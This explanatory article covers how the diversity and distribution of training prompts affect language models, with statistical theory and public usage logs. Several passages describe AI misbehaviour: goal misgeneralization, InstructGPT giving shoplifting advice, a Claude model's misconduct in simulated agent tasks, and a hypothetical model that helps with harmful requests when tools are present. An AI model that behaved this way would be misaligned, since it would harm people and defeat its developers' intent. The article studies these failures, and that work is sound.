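# The diversity of user prompts in training data, and how well it prepares language models for real use

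## Where prompts enter the training of a language model

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers build one in two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to continue passages from a very large body of text, much of it from the web. In fine-tuning, developers turn the model into an assistant that answers people. For example, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that a model fresh from pretraining may follow the question "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals, while a fine-tuned model answers that it is Paris.

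Fine-tuning uses prompts, which are the inputs a model answers. Developers choose a finite set of them, from a thousand to several million, but once the model is in use, people and programs send it whatever they like. Researchers who study the diversity of training prompts want to know how closely those prompts should match the ones sent in real use, whether they should be even more varied, and when a developer would do better to work on something other than prompts.

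### What a prompt contains

A chatbot's model receives much more than the sentence the user typed, though users are likely to think of that sentence as the prompt and may not know the rest exists. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes the input as a list of messages, each with a role. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages from the person using it. Assistant messages are usually the model's own earlier replies, and tool messages contain the output of programs such as a web browser. A system or developer message also lists the tools the model may call and explains how to call them.

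A developer or business can place instructions, commonly called the system prompt, before the conversation. Software called the chat template then joins these instructions and the conversation's messages into one sequence of text, with markers between the messages. The last marker opens the assistant's turn.

The same typed sentence can belong to many different prompts. "Can you fix this?" means one thing under the system prompt of a letter-writing service and another in a programming tool with access to the user's files. A training set with widely varied user messages can still be narrow if every conversation has the same system prompt and no tools.

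A prompt distribution is how often each kind of prompt occurs in a given setting. The deployment distribution is the distribution of prompts people send a model in real use. When this differs from the training distribution, researchers call the difference distribution shift. They call a prompt out of distribution if it is unlike those in the training set.

### One prompt through three stages

Suppose a tenant types "can you fix this, its to my landlord, heatings been out since nov, dont want him angry but hes legally supposed to?? also my deposit" and pastes in half a draft. It is hard to tell whether the tenant wants a tidier letter, legal advice, or a second letter about the deposit.

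A prompt like this could be used in any of three stages of fine-tuning. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the sequence for InstructGPT, the OpenAI system whose approach later systems followed. They used about 13,000 prompts in the first stage, 33,000 in the second and 31,000 in the third.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate given responses to given prompts. For InstructGPT, contractors known as labelers wrote the responses. The labeler who gets the tenant's message has to guess what the tenant meant, and writes, say, a firm and civil letter about the heating, with an offer to deal with the deposit next. In the notation of *Select and Improve* (2026), the training set is a collection of pairs (x, y), a prompt and a response, and training adjusts the model π to maximise

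Σ log π(y | x),

the sum of the log-probabilities that the model gives to each response after its prompt. Developers usually leave the words of the prompt itself out of the sum, Lambert explains. The model therefore doesn't learn to write like a tenant. It learns what to do after a tenant has written.

The prompts chosen at this stage determine which behaviours people demonstrate. If every prompt is clear, no example shows a good answer to an unclear one. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labelers to infer each user's intent, and to skip a prompt if its task was very unclear. Skipping is reasonable, since a wrong guess makes a bad demonstration, but it removes the hardest of the unclear prompts, which users will keep sending. The tenant's message might well have been one of them.

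In the second stage the developers train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number for how good the response is. The model from the first stage writes several versions of the letter. One is warm and leaves out the law, one threatens court in its first line, and one asks the tenant which problem to take first. A labeler ranks them. InstructGPT's labelers saw between four and nine responses to a prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. Training then adjusts the reward model r to minimise the average, over all pairs, of

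−log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of 1 amounts to a prediction that a labeler would pick the higher-scoring letter 73% of the time.

Here the prompts determine which kinds of requests developers measure human preferences on. A ranking of letters to a landlord is evidence of what people prefer in such letters, and probably in complaints generally, but it is doubtful evidence of what they prefer in answers to medical questions. The measurements are noisy even for the prompts used. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and they point out that a labeler may misread what the user wanted. A labeler may not realize, for example, that the tenant preferred the blunt version of the letter.

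Reward models score responses less accurately when the text differs from their training data. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment with a reward model whose accuracy was 72.3% on prompts and responses similar to its training data. Accuracy fell to 70.29% when the experimenters translated the prompts into other languages, and to 65.69% when they replaced some words in the responses with random ones. The two drops are not really comparable, because random words make responses stranger than a working model would write. Still, responses as well as prompts can differ from the training data.

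The third stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Now the prompt arrives with no human answer attached. The model writes a letter to the landlord, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring letters more likely. Lambert treats the prompts as the starting states of the problem, the positions from which the model begins to act. Training maximises the average, over prompts x from the set and responses y that the model itself writes, of

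r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ),

where π₀ is the model from the first stage and β sets the penalty for drifting away from it.

The average runs over the prompt set, so each kind of request is weighted by how often it appears. A kind that makes up one prompt in a thousand contributes about a thousandth of the total. An absent kind contributes nothing, and the model's behaviour on it changes only as a side effect of training on other kinds. *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes a further limit, that reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes". If the model never tries asking the tenant a question, training cannot reinforce asking, even if the reward model would have scored the question highly.

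Reinforcement learning on a narrow set of prompts does not always damage a model's other abilities. Lambert reports that Tülu 3, an open recipe from Lambert's own group, applied reinforcement learning only to mathematics prompts, and that the model kept its abilities across a broad range of tasks. Keeping those abilities is a less demanding test than gaining new ones, though.

Few developers now run the three stages only once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes production training as an ongoing process in which preference data, safety policies and reward models keep changing. According to *What Broke & Why*, developers often skip preference tuning for mathematics and for agent tasks, where the model uses tools over several steps, and instead reward answers that pass an automatic check. Training sets have also grown. *Rufus-Air* (2026), another open recipe, has 9.01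 million examples in its supervised stage, roughly 700 times as many as InstructGPT. Agent tasks are its largest category by number of examples but supply a far smaller share of the training tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). The supervised objective is summed over tokens, so a category's share of the prompts can be a poor guide to its share of the training.

### Size, diversity, match and response quality

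When developers say they have improved their training prompts, they could mean several things. The size of a prompt set is the number of prompts it contains. Its diversity is how many different kinds of prompts it contains and how evenly it spreads over them. Its match is how closely the distribution of its prompts follows the distribution in deployment. The quality of the paired responses is separate because it is not a property of the prompts.

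A hypothetical charity runs a chat assistant for tenants. Of the prompts it receives, 90% are requests for help with a letter, 6% are about legal rights, 3% are about forms, and 1% are from people whose landlord has changed the locks that night. Each training set below has only one of the four properties.

| Property | A set that has it | What is wrong with the set otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A million requests to translate a sentence into French, with unchecked machine translations | One kind of request, which tenants don't send; many bad responses |
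| Diversity | 100 prompts of 100 kinds, among them a chess puzzle, a haiku and a spreadsheet formula, with hasty answers | Small; almost nothing a tenant would ask; careless responses |
| Match | 100 prompts that the charity picked at random from its own conversations, with a weak model's answers | Small; about 90 letters; poor responses |
| Response quality | 100 long-division exercises, with worked answers from a careful teacher | Small; one kind of request; no use to tenants |

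Coverage, which is easily confused with match, is the share of deployment prompts that have something similar in the training set. If the charity picked 25 prompts of each of its four kinds, the set would cover everything but match badly, since a quarter of it would concern lock-outs, which make up only 1% of deployment prompts. The random sample of 100 matches well, but it has a 37% chance of containing no lock-outs (0.99 to the power 100). Even then its coverage could be 99%, because every deployment prompt counts equally, however high the stakes. Coverage also depends on what counts as similar. If all housing problems count as similar to each other, the letters cover the lock-outs too.

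*Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) found that random sampling comes close to good coverage when the data belong to a single domain, but not when they span several.

*FineInstructions* (2026) used 4.3 million templates to generate about 1.08 billion instructions. This set is very diverse by ordinary standards, but the templates were used unevenly. No template accounts for more than 0.09% of the instructions, but that is still nearly a million, while most templates produced fewer than a thousand. The number of templates also doesn't measure whether users ask for the same things in the same proportions.

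"Quality" may be the least precise of these words. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, write that researchers often leave it underspecified. They scored training examples on various simple measures, fine-tuned separately on the low-, middle- and high-scoring examples, and compared the results. The best predictor of an example's usefulness was its response ratio, which measures how much of the example is the answer.

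Well-known training sets differ in several of these respects at once. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) describes three of them: LIMA, with 1,000 carefully chosen pairs, many from websites such as Stack Exchange; Alpaca-Cleaned, with 52,000 pairs generated by an OpenAI model; and Tülu-v2, with 326,000 pairs from many sources. If a model trained on one of these sets beats a model trained on another, the result alone doesn't show which property was responsible. Lambert's working rules are that the best prompts resemble the tasks of interest and that returns diminish quickly beyond about a million prompts, but these are a practitioner's summary and don't separate the causes.

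### Why this concerns alignment as well as skill

A model given an unfamiliar prompt may do the task poorly, or it may competently do the wrong thing. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) calls these capability misgeneralization and goal misgeneralization, respectively. Goal misgeneralization can happen even if all the feedback in training was correct, because more than one rule may fit the training data, and the model may learn one that its developers did not intend.

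Their simplest example uses Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They showed it ten dialogues in which the assistant evaluates an arithmetic expression after asking the user for the values of exactly two unknowns. The model also handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when given 6 + 2, which has none, it often asked a needless question such as "What's 6?" The ten dialogues were consistent with both "ask for what is missing" and "ask at least once before answering". Because the dialogues were in the model's prompt and not in a fine-tuning set, the example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't test fine-tuning.

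The landlord letters leave the same kind of gap. If a model is trained only on letters from honest tenants, the rule "polish any letter" fits the data as well as "polish any letter that isn't a fraud". The two rules lead to different behaviour only when somebody asks for help with something like a forged eviction notice. Making the model more capable does not close the gap. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that better planning can make a model more effective at pursuing the wrong goal.

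Shah and colleagues suggest that this may have happened to InstructGPT, which gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. They suspect that its fine-tuning included few harmful requests, so that giving an informative answer always looked right. They also raise another possible explanation, that labelers preferred the harmful answer because Ouyang and colleagues had told them to put helpfulness first during training. In that case, the model learnt what the feedback rewarded, and more harmful requests with the same labels would have made matters worse. It is still unclear which explanation is right. A later case points more clearly to missing coverage. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) largely attribute a Claude model's misconduct in simulated agent tasks to safety training that was almost all chat.

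Greater variety in training can help if it includes situations where the rules a model might learn would lead to different behavior. In a small computer game that Shah and colleagues built, an agent had to collect apples and could pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes saw stretches without monsters and did not make this mistake. More 25-step episodes would have added data but few stretches without monsters.

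It is hard to know beforehand which kinds of variety matter, because some features of the world stay the same throughout training. Shah and colleagues give the absence of a pandemic as an example. If one began, a scheduling assistant that had only booked restaurants might go on booking them. They designed many of their examples to go wrong, so the examples show that the failure is possible but give little idea of how common it is.

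## What statistical theory says about mismatch and variety

Statisticians dealt with mismatched data long before language models existed, for instance in surveys whose respondents differ from the wider population. In one version of the problem, called covariate shift, inputs arrive in different proportions in training and in use, while the right answer to each input stays the same. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues (2007) mention spam filtering and robot control as examples in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*. For a language model, the inputs are prompts, and users may ask for more poems than the developers expected even though the qualities of a good poem are the same as in training.

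### Expected error and importance weights

A model's expected error is a sum over the kinds of prompt it receives:

expected error = Σ (share of prompts of kind k) × (error rate on kind k).

Suppose a training set is 90% factual questions and 10% open writing, and the model fails on 5% of questions and 30% of writing requests. If its developers test it on prompts held back from that set, they will measure an error of 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%. If users then send 20% questions and 80% writing requests, the expected error is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 30% = 25%. The error is higher because writing requests make up a larger share of real use than of the developers' test, while the failure rate on each task stays the same.

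The standard correction goes back to Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. It multiplies each training example's loss by an importance weight:

w(x) = (frequency of x in deployment) / (frequency of x in training).

A question gets a weight of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, and a writing request gets 0.8/0.1, or 8. The weighted error on the training mix is then 0.9 × 0.22 × 5% + 0.1 × 8 × 30%, or 25%, which is correct. To calculate this, the developers needed to know the proportions of questions and writing requests in deployment, but they didn't need any graded answers from deployment.

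This has a price. A thousand training prompts include only 100 writing requests, and weighting makes those 100 count for more without adding any. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size, which *On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* (2021) traces to the statistician Leslie Kish:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

The weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to about 6,444, so the 1,000 weighted examples have an effective sample size of about 155. Kish's measure is approximate because it assumes that weights are unrelated to outcomes, as the description of the survey software *balance* (2023) explains. Here they are related because the writing requests have both the large weights and the high error rate. Directly calculating how precisely the 1,000 prompts estimate the deployment error gives an effective sample size of about 140.

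Developers can also correct part of the shift by raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, the weights become 0.47 and 2.83. The training set then behaves like a mix of 60% questions and 40% writing, and its effective size is 500. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between correcting the shift and keeping the variance low. The best power depends on things developers rarely know, such as how severe the shift is and how noisy the data are.

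Real prompts don't come sorted into two kinds with known shares, so developers have to estimate the weights. Sugiyama and colleagues tested several ways to do this on nine small datasets, with 100 training examples each and inputs of 7 to 21 numbers. Estimating the two frequencies separately and dividing one by the other gave a test error 7% higher, on average, than using no weights. Their method, which estimates the ratio directly, lowered error by 6%. Numerical representations of text usually have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and estimating frequencies gets harder with more dimensions.

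### When matching is the right aim

Shimodaira also showed that, with plenty of data, these weights are the best choice only if the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters gives the right answer everywhere. For example, a straight line can't match a curve everywhere, and the weights determine where it fits best. If the model can represent the right answers, unweighted training is best.

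In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) extended the second result to limited data. They proved that, across a broad class of models, no method improves on plain unweighted training by more than a constant factor. They argue that large modern models are close to well-specified because they can represent almost anything.

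It would be easy to conclude that a large model's training mix doesn't matter. That doesn't follow, because Ge and colleagues compared methods for using a given training set and did not compare training sets. Their bound on the model's excess error is proportional to

Tr( I_T · I_S⁻¹ ) / n,

where n is the number of training examples, I_S measures how much the training inputs reveal about the model's parameters, and I_T measures how much deployment error depends on those parameters. (Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.) The bound is large when deployment depends on things the training prompts reveal little about.

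If all kinds of prompt are equally hard to learn, and practice on one kind doesn't help with another, the formula reduces to the sum over kinds of (deployment share / training share), divided by n. When the training set has questions and writing in the same proportions as deployment, the sum is 2. For the mismatched set it is 0.22 + 8 = 8.22, so the developers would need about four times as many prompts to reach the same accuracy.

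In the same simplified formula, the sum is smallest when each kind's training share is proportional to the square root of its deployment share, rather than equal to it. The tenants' charity would do best with about 65% letters, 17% legal rights, 12% forms and 7% lock-outs, although lock-outs are only 1% of the prompts it receives. That mix would cut the bound by almost half compared with a matched set of the same size. An extra lock-out example helps more than an extra letter because a matched set already has thousands of letters and only a handful of lock-outs. Practice on letters probably helps somewhat with lock-outs, which would shrink the advantage. Still, the result is a reason to spread training data more evenly across kinds of prompt than they appear in deployment, even when a developer cares only about average error.

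### Rare and absent prompts

Importance weights cannot correct for a kind of prompt that never occurs in training, because the weight would be a positive number divided by zero and there would be no example to apply it to. Sugiyama and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that every possible input has some chance of appearing in training.

Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* that when the training set lacks some kinds of prompts found in deployment, the weighted training error is always lower than the true deployment error, because the terms for the missing kinds drop out of the sum. Suppose 5% of deployment prompts ask for help with code, the training set has none, and the model fails on 60% of them. The weighted estimate then leaves out three percentage points of error, and reweighting the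 other prompts can't reveal the omission.

Their remedy is to collect some examples of what is missing and add them to the training set. They illustrated it with coloured points in a grid of four squares. The training set covered two of the squares, and they had just one further example from each of the four. Weighting alone happened to work in one version of the puzzle but failed completely in the other. Their method did well in both.

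A kind of prompt can also be missing by bad luck, as lock-outs might be from the charity's random sample. If it makes up a fraction f of deployment prompts, the chance that n random draws include it at least once is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−nf).

If a kind of prompt makes up one in 10,000, the chance of drawing it at least once is 63% with 10,000 draws and 95% with 30,000. InstructGPT's final stage used about 31,000 prompts, so a random sample of that size would probably include that kind, but only about three times. A developer would need about 157,000 draws for a 95% chance of getting at least ten examples.

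Rare kinds of prompt may each matter little, but there can be a great many of them. If 1,000 kinds each make up one prompt in 10,000, together they are a tenth of all traffic. A random sample of 10,000 prompts would miss about 368 of these kinds, and a sample of 30,000 would still miss about 50. In a service that receives a million prompts a day, people would send each missing kind about 100 times a day. Searching for rare kinds, or deliberately writing examples, is much more efficient than waiting for them to turn up at random.

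### Rules that fit the training data by accident

Variety lets a model practise each kind of prompt, and it can also keep the model from learning unintended rules like those Shah and colleagues describe.

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests, and all the harmful requests in the training set are plain chat. The set also contains harmless requests, some with tools and some without. Two rules then fit:

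| Prompt | In the training set? | Rule A: refuse harmful requests | Rule B: refuse harmful requests when there are no tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plain chat | Yes | Refuse | Refuse |
| Harmless, plain chat | Yes | Help | Help |
| Harmless, with tools | Yes | Help | Help |
| Harmful, with tools | No | Refuse | Help |

Both rules have zero error on everything in the set, so adding a million plain chats or reweighting the existing prompts wouldn't separate them. Only harmful requests with tools would, and a sample that matches deployment may contain few of those if they are rare among real prompts.

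*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Di Langosco et al., 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, so an agent earned the same reward whether it learned to get the coin or to go to the end. When the experimenters moved the coin, agents often ran past it to the end of the level. They did this less often as the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin increased.

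When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with training coins spread over only the last 20% of the level, the agents learned to find coins anywhere in it. The coin's position had to vary enough that it no longer always coincided with the end of the level, and a fairly narrow range was sufficient. The same may not hold for language models, because prompts can vary in far more ways than a coin's position.

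Adding other kinds of variety to training data may not correct an accidental correlation in it. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, fine-tuned image models to recognise hair colour. Fine-tuning on 64 examples chosen to remove such a correlation produced a more robust model than using all of CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs. The small set lacked the misleading pattern, and although it was not diverse, pretraining had already taught the model to handle much of the remaining variety.

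Variety also slows training. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, trained very small language models on artificial sequences in which 100 facts appeared in up to nine of ten possible contexts. Every model eventually scored perfectly on the combinations of fact and context that it had seen, so those scores didn't show which models would fail on new combinations. Models could fail when each fact had appeared in only one or two contexts, depending on how the contexts differed, and in some set-ups no amount of further training helped. Greater variety prevented these failures but slowed the learning of facts, and an intermediate amount worked best when training time was short. Finding out how much variety is enough for a full-sized model requires experiments that vary the number of instructions.

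### Where language models strain the theory

The simple account treats the training set as the source of everything a model knows. A language model reaches fine-tuning with most of its abilities already in place. Cohen-Wang and colleagues analysed this for logistic regression, a simple classifier. They proved that after fine-tuning the parameters are the sum of two parts:

final parameters = (a part set by the fine-tuning data) + (the part of the starting parameters that those data never touch).

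Fine-tuning decides the model's behaviour where new inputs vary only in ways the fine-tuning inputs did, and pretraining decides it where they vary in other ways. Their experiments with image models are consistent with this. Pretraining helped with upside-down pictures, which were absent from the fine-tuning data, but it helped very little when a colour tint that had accompanied certain labels in training stopped doing so. If language models behave similarly, a model may cope well with a kind of prompt missing from its fine-tuning set, but a larger pretrained model won't remove the ambiguity between Rule A and Rule B.

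The right answer may also depend on who is asking. A nurse and a worried parent could type the same question about a dose and need different answers. If nurses wrote most of the training prompts and parents write most of the deployment prompts, the right answer to the same words differs between training and deployment, so the shift is no longer a covariate shift in the text. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, show that standard corrections can then overestimate performance. Information can also be in the text but missing from the numerical representation used to compute the weights. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on altered versions of competition mathematics problems. The standard correction overestimated its performance, and by more when the alterations changed a problem's logic than when they changed only surface details.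 Training smaller models against an assumed worst case for the missing information improved results at first, but results worsened as that worst case became more extreme. For chatbots, a system prompt that describes the users would supply some of the missing information.

A third difficulty is that a large network may fit every training example, whatever the weights. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained classifiers with weight ratios as extreme as 256 to 1. The weights had a clear effect early in training, but it usually faded. Removing examples of one class, by contrast, did change the final model. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain why in a simple case. Giving an example a weight of 8 is the same as including it eight times. Once a linear classifier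 separates the classes perfectly, further training moves its boundary towards a position that depends only on where the examples lie, which copies don't change. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the usual cross-entropy loss, and found that the weights regained their effect under a loss that falls off more slowly. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) are more pessimistic. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, they showed that a broad family of reweighting methods produces large models close to those from unweighted training, and that light regularisation doesn't change this.

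These results probably apply less to language models than they seem to. In Byrd and Lipton's test on BERT, an early language model, the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 passes through the data to settle, while developers usually fine-tuned BERT for three or four. A prompt can also have many good responses, so a model that has not memorised its training set still has to trade off errors on some examples against errors on others.

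Recent evidence shows that weights can make a large difference in pretraining. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics. Doubling the weight on the mathematics loss, with the same data, raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 27.67 to 38.59. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose slightly, from 31.40 to 32.27. Larger weights improved mathematics further but eventually reduced general knowledge. Unlike Byrd and Lipton's classifiers, a model at this stage is far from fitting all its data. Fine-tuning on a few thousand prompts lies between these two cases, and weights are likely to matter less the more often training repeats the same examples.

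## How users' prompts differ from academic test items

To use the importance weights described above, a developer has to estimate how often each kind of prompt occurs in deployment. The main evidence comes from usage logs, which record conversations between users and a deployed model. A few logs are public, and the companies that run chatbots publish summaries of their own logs.

### A test item and a request

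An item in an academic dataset might read: "Is this review positive or negative? The soup was cold and the waiter forgot our drinks." The right answer is "negative", and a program can check it.

A user might paste a whole page of restaurant reviews into a chatbot, including the menus and cookie notice, and type "reply to the 2 star one pls, its my tías place so warm pero no muy formal. also can they post a pic of her kid??" After reading the draft, the user might add "shorter, and dont say sorry".

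Both inputs concern an unhappy diner, but only the test item contains everything needed to answer it. The user's request doesn't say which country's law applies to the photograph or whether the waiter really forgot the drinks. It also has two aims, and the user may care much more about the child's picture than about the reply. The page could contain several two-star reviews, which would make it unclear which one the user means. The model also has to choose between Spanish and English, and it needs the earlier draft to make sense of "dont say sorry". The typing errors are probably the smallest difficulty for a current model.

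No answer key could list every good reply to a user's prompt. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* that WildBench, a benchmark built from real conversations, gives each conversation its own checklist of about 11 questions on the model's response. Most widely used benchmarks stop after one exchange. *ShareChat* (2025), which presents a collection of chatbot conversations, points out that users ask follow-up questions and change their goals, and that even strong models become less reliable when users give instructions over several turns.

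### What the public logs contain

The most widely used public log is WildChat. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built it by offering free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to share their conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they collected just over a million conversations from 204,736 internet addresses, 22% of them in the United States, 16% in Russia and 10% in China.

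LMSYS-Chat-1M is about the same size. It comes from a website where visitors could chat with one of 25 models or compare the answers of two. According to *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), visitors did not need an account or have to pay.

Zhao and colleagues compared these logs with several earlier datasets. A language model wrote the instructions in Alpaca, and people wrote those in Dolly specially for training. ShareGPT consists of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share.

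| Dataset | Conversations | User messages per conversation | Average tokens per user message | English share of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 52,002 | 1.00 | 20 | One language only |
| Dolly | 15,011 | 1.00 | 110 | One language only |
| ShareGPT | 94,145 | 3.51 | 94 | 92% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000,000 | 2.02 | 70 | 78% |
| WildChat | 1,039,785 | 2.54 | 296 | 53% |

About 59% of WildChat conversations end after one exchange, so single-turn test items match most of them in length. But the conversations average 2.54 user messages, which means about 61% of the prompts the model has to answer come after the opening message. A training set of only opening messages would leave out most of these prompts.

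The average user message in WildChat is 296 tokens long, with a standard deviation of 1,609, so most messages are fairly short and a few are very long, probably because users paste text into them. In *Show or Tell*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) split 211,414 WildChat requests into the task, its context, any role assigned to the model, and the remaining wording. In one of their sample prompts, the user asks for a two-page summary, pastes in a research paper and then demands no extra words. The researchers found that users put much less wording around requests to a chatbot than people put around requests to each other on Wikipedia's discussion pages.

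After English, the most common languages in WildChat are Chinese (13% of turns) and Russian (12%). Zhao and colleagues assigned one language to each turn, so their count would not reflect the mix of languages in the restaurant message.

They also classified 1,000 English conversations by task. Writing help, including creative writing, made up 62%, analysis 14%, coding 7%, factual questions 6% and mathematics 6%. (Open-ended writing was also the largest use in OpenAI's earlier count for InstructGPT.) So the tasks that are easiest to score automatically make up a small part of this log.

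The logs also contain requests that dataset writers rarely think of or prefer to leave out. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6% of user turns in WildChat as toxic, most of them for sexual content, and 3% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, compared with 0.01% in Alpaca. Training a model only on Alpaca would therefore expose it to almost no such requests before it reached users.

Zhao and colleagues tested how well each dataset covers the others by fine-tuning the same small model on each one and measuring how well it then predicted the prompts in the rest. The model trained on WildChat predicted the prompts in ShareGPT and Open Assistant better than any model except the one trained on the set being predicted, and it came close to the best on Alpaca and Dolly. This suggests that real prompts cover much of what dataset writers produce. But WildChat is also much larger than those sets, which may account for some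 of its advantage.

### How typical WildChat's users are

Zhao and colleagues hosted their chatbots on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) therefore supposes that WildChat's users are more technical than most. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) were able to check this against random samples of people using Bing Copilot, Microsoft's consumer chatbot, in 2024. They applied one set of categories to both services. Among people active on ten days or fewer, the differences were large:

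| Subject of conversation | Bing Copilot | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing and editing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.6% |

WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users, but differed from them in some ways. A training set matched to WildChat would contain about six times as much creative writing as occasional Copilot users asked for.

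The categories are another source of uncertainty. Programming is 14.5% of WildChat in this table, but coding was 7% in the count by Zhao and colleagues, which used a different sample and classifier. If a developer calculated importance weights from these figures, the weight on programming could differ by about a factor of two depending on which count the developer used.

Anthropic ran into the same mismatch when it let outside researchers study Claude conversations without reading them. The researchers wrote questions for a model to answer about each conversation and tested them first on WildChat. *Enabling independent research* (2026) reports that some questions that had worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, because WildChat has more casual and creative use.

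### What companies report about their own users

A company can sample its own traffic instead of relying on volunteers. In 2025, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, OpenAI did so with the Harvard economist David Deming. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports a sample of 1.5 million conversations, while *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a news summary, reports 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations.

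The mix of requests to ChatGPT changed quickly. According to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, writing fell from 36% of messages to 24% in a year, while requests for information rose from 14% to 24%. Practical guidance stayed at about 29%. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. If a training set had matched ChatGPT's traffic at the start of that year, its share of writing requests would have been 50% too high by the end.

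Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), the newest general report on Claude, classifies conversations by what Claude produced. Explanations made up 17%, documents and reports 15%, and guidance 11%, while code and technical work of all kinds made up about a sixth. These figures cover ordinary chat and Cowork, a product for longer tasks, but not the programming tool Claude Code.

Earlier editions used seven-day samples. The June report sampled continuously, which shows how much a short sample can miss. Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Recipe requests were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average. On April 14, the day before the American tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May, so a developer who collected prompts during one week in May would have had few of them.

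The product also affects how people ask for things. When Claude wrote a blog post or article in chat or Cowork, the median conversation had 13 rounds. For similar requests in Claude Code, the median session had a single human prompt. Anthropic says chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, because more and more sessions are long tasks that Claude carries out with tools.

Two later studies are narrower. In *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), Stanford researchers used their own questions to analyze 249,834 randomly sampled Claude conversations. More than half involved consequential work, which affects other people or is hard to undo, although earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such tasks for themselves. In November 2026, Anthropic published a study of 207,049 research sessions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers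 on Data Analysis*, about a third of the sessions in Claude (33.7%) were for analyzing data, as were nearly half of those in Claude Code (48.1%).

### Repetition

WildChat kept growing after its first release. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) describes the extended version, WildChat-4.8M, as covering April 2023 to July 2025. Judging by its name, it has more than four times as much material as the original. Suh and colleagues cleaned both versions to train a model that imitates users, and the number of conversations left after each step suggests a different ratio.

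| After this step | Original WildChat | WildChat-4.8M |
|---|---|---|
| Removing conversations flagged as toxic | 837,989 | 3,199,860 |
| Removing exact duplicates | 826,319 | 2,869,082 |
| Removing conversations already in the original | – | 2,110,103 |
| Keeping only English | 474,405 | 1,016,665 |
| Removing repeated word sequences | 301,396 | 247,830 |

The last step removed every conversation whose opening message contained a seven-word sequence that occurred more than 100 times in the collection. It cut the extension's English conversations by 76% and the original's by 36%. Although the extension added about 15 months of collecting, it had fewer English conversations left after this step than the original.

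Removing exact duplicates shrank the extension by only about a tenth, so most of the repetition is in prompts that share a template and differ in the rest. Hicke and Tomlinson independently found huge batches of prompts with identical templates, for tasks such as translating text or picking out names, which made the number of conversations jump late in the collection period. These prompts look automated. Hicke and Tomlinson avoided most of them by leaving out everything from September 2024 onwards.

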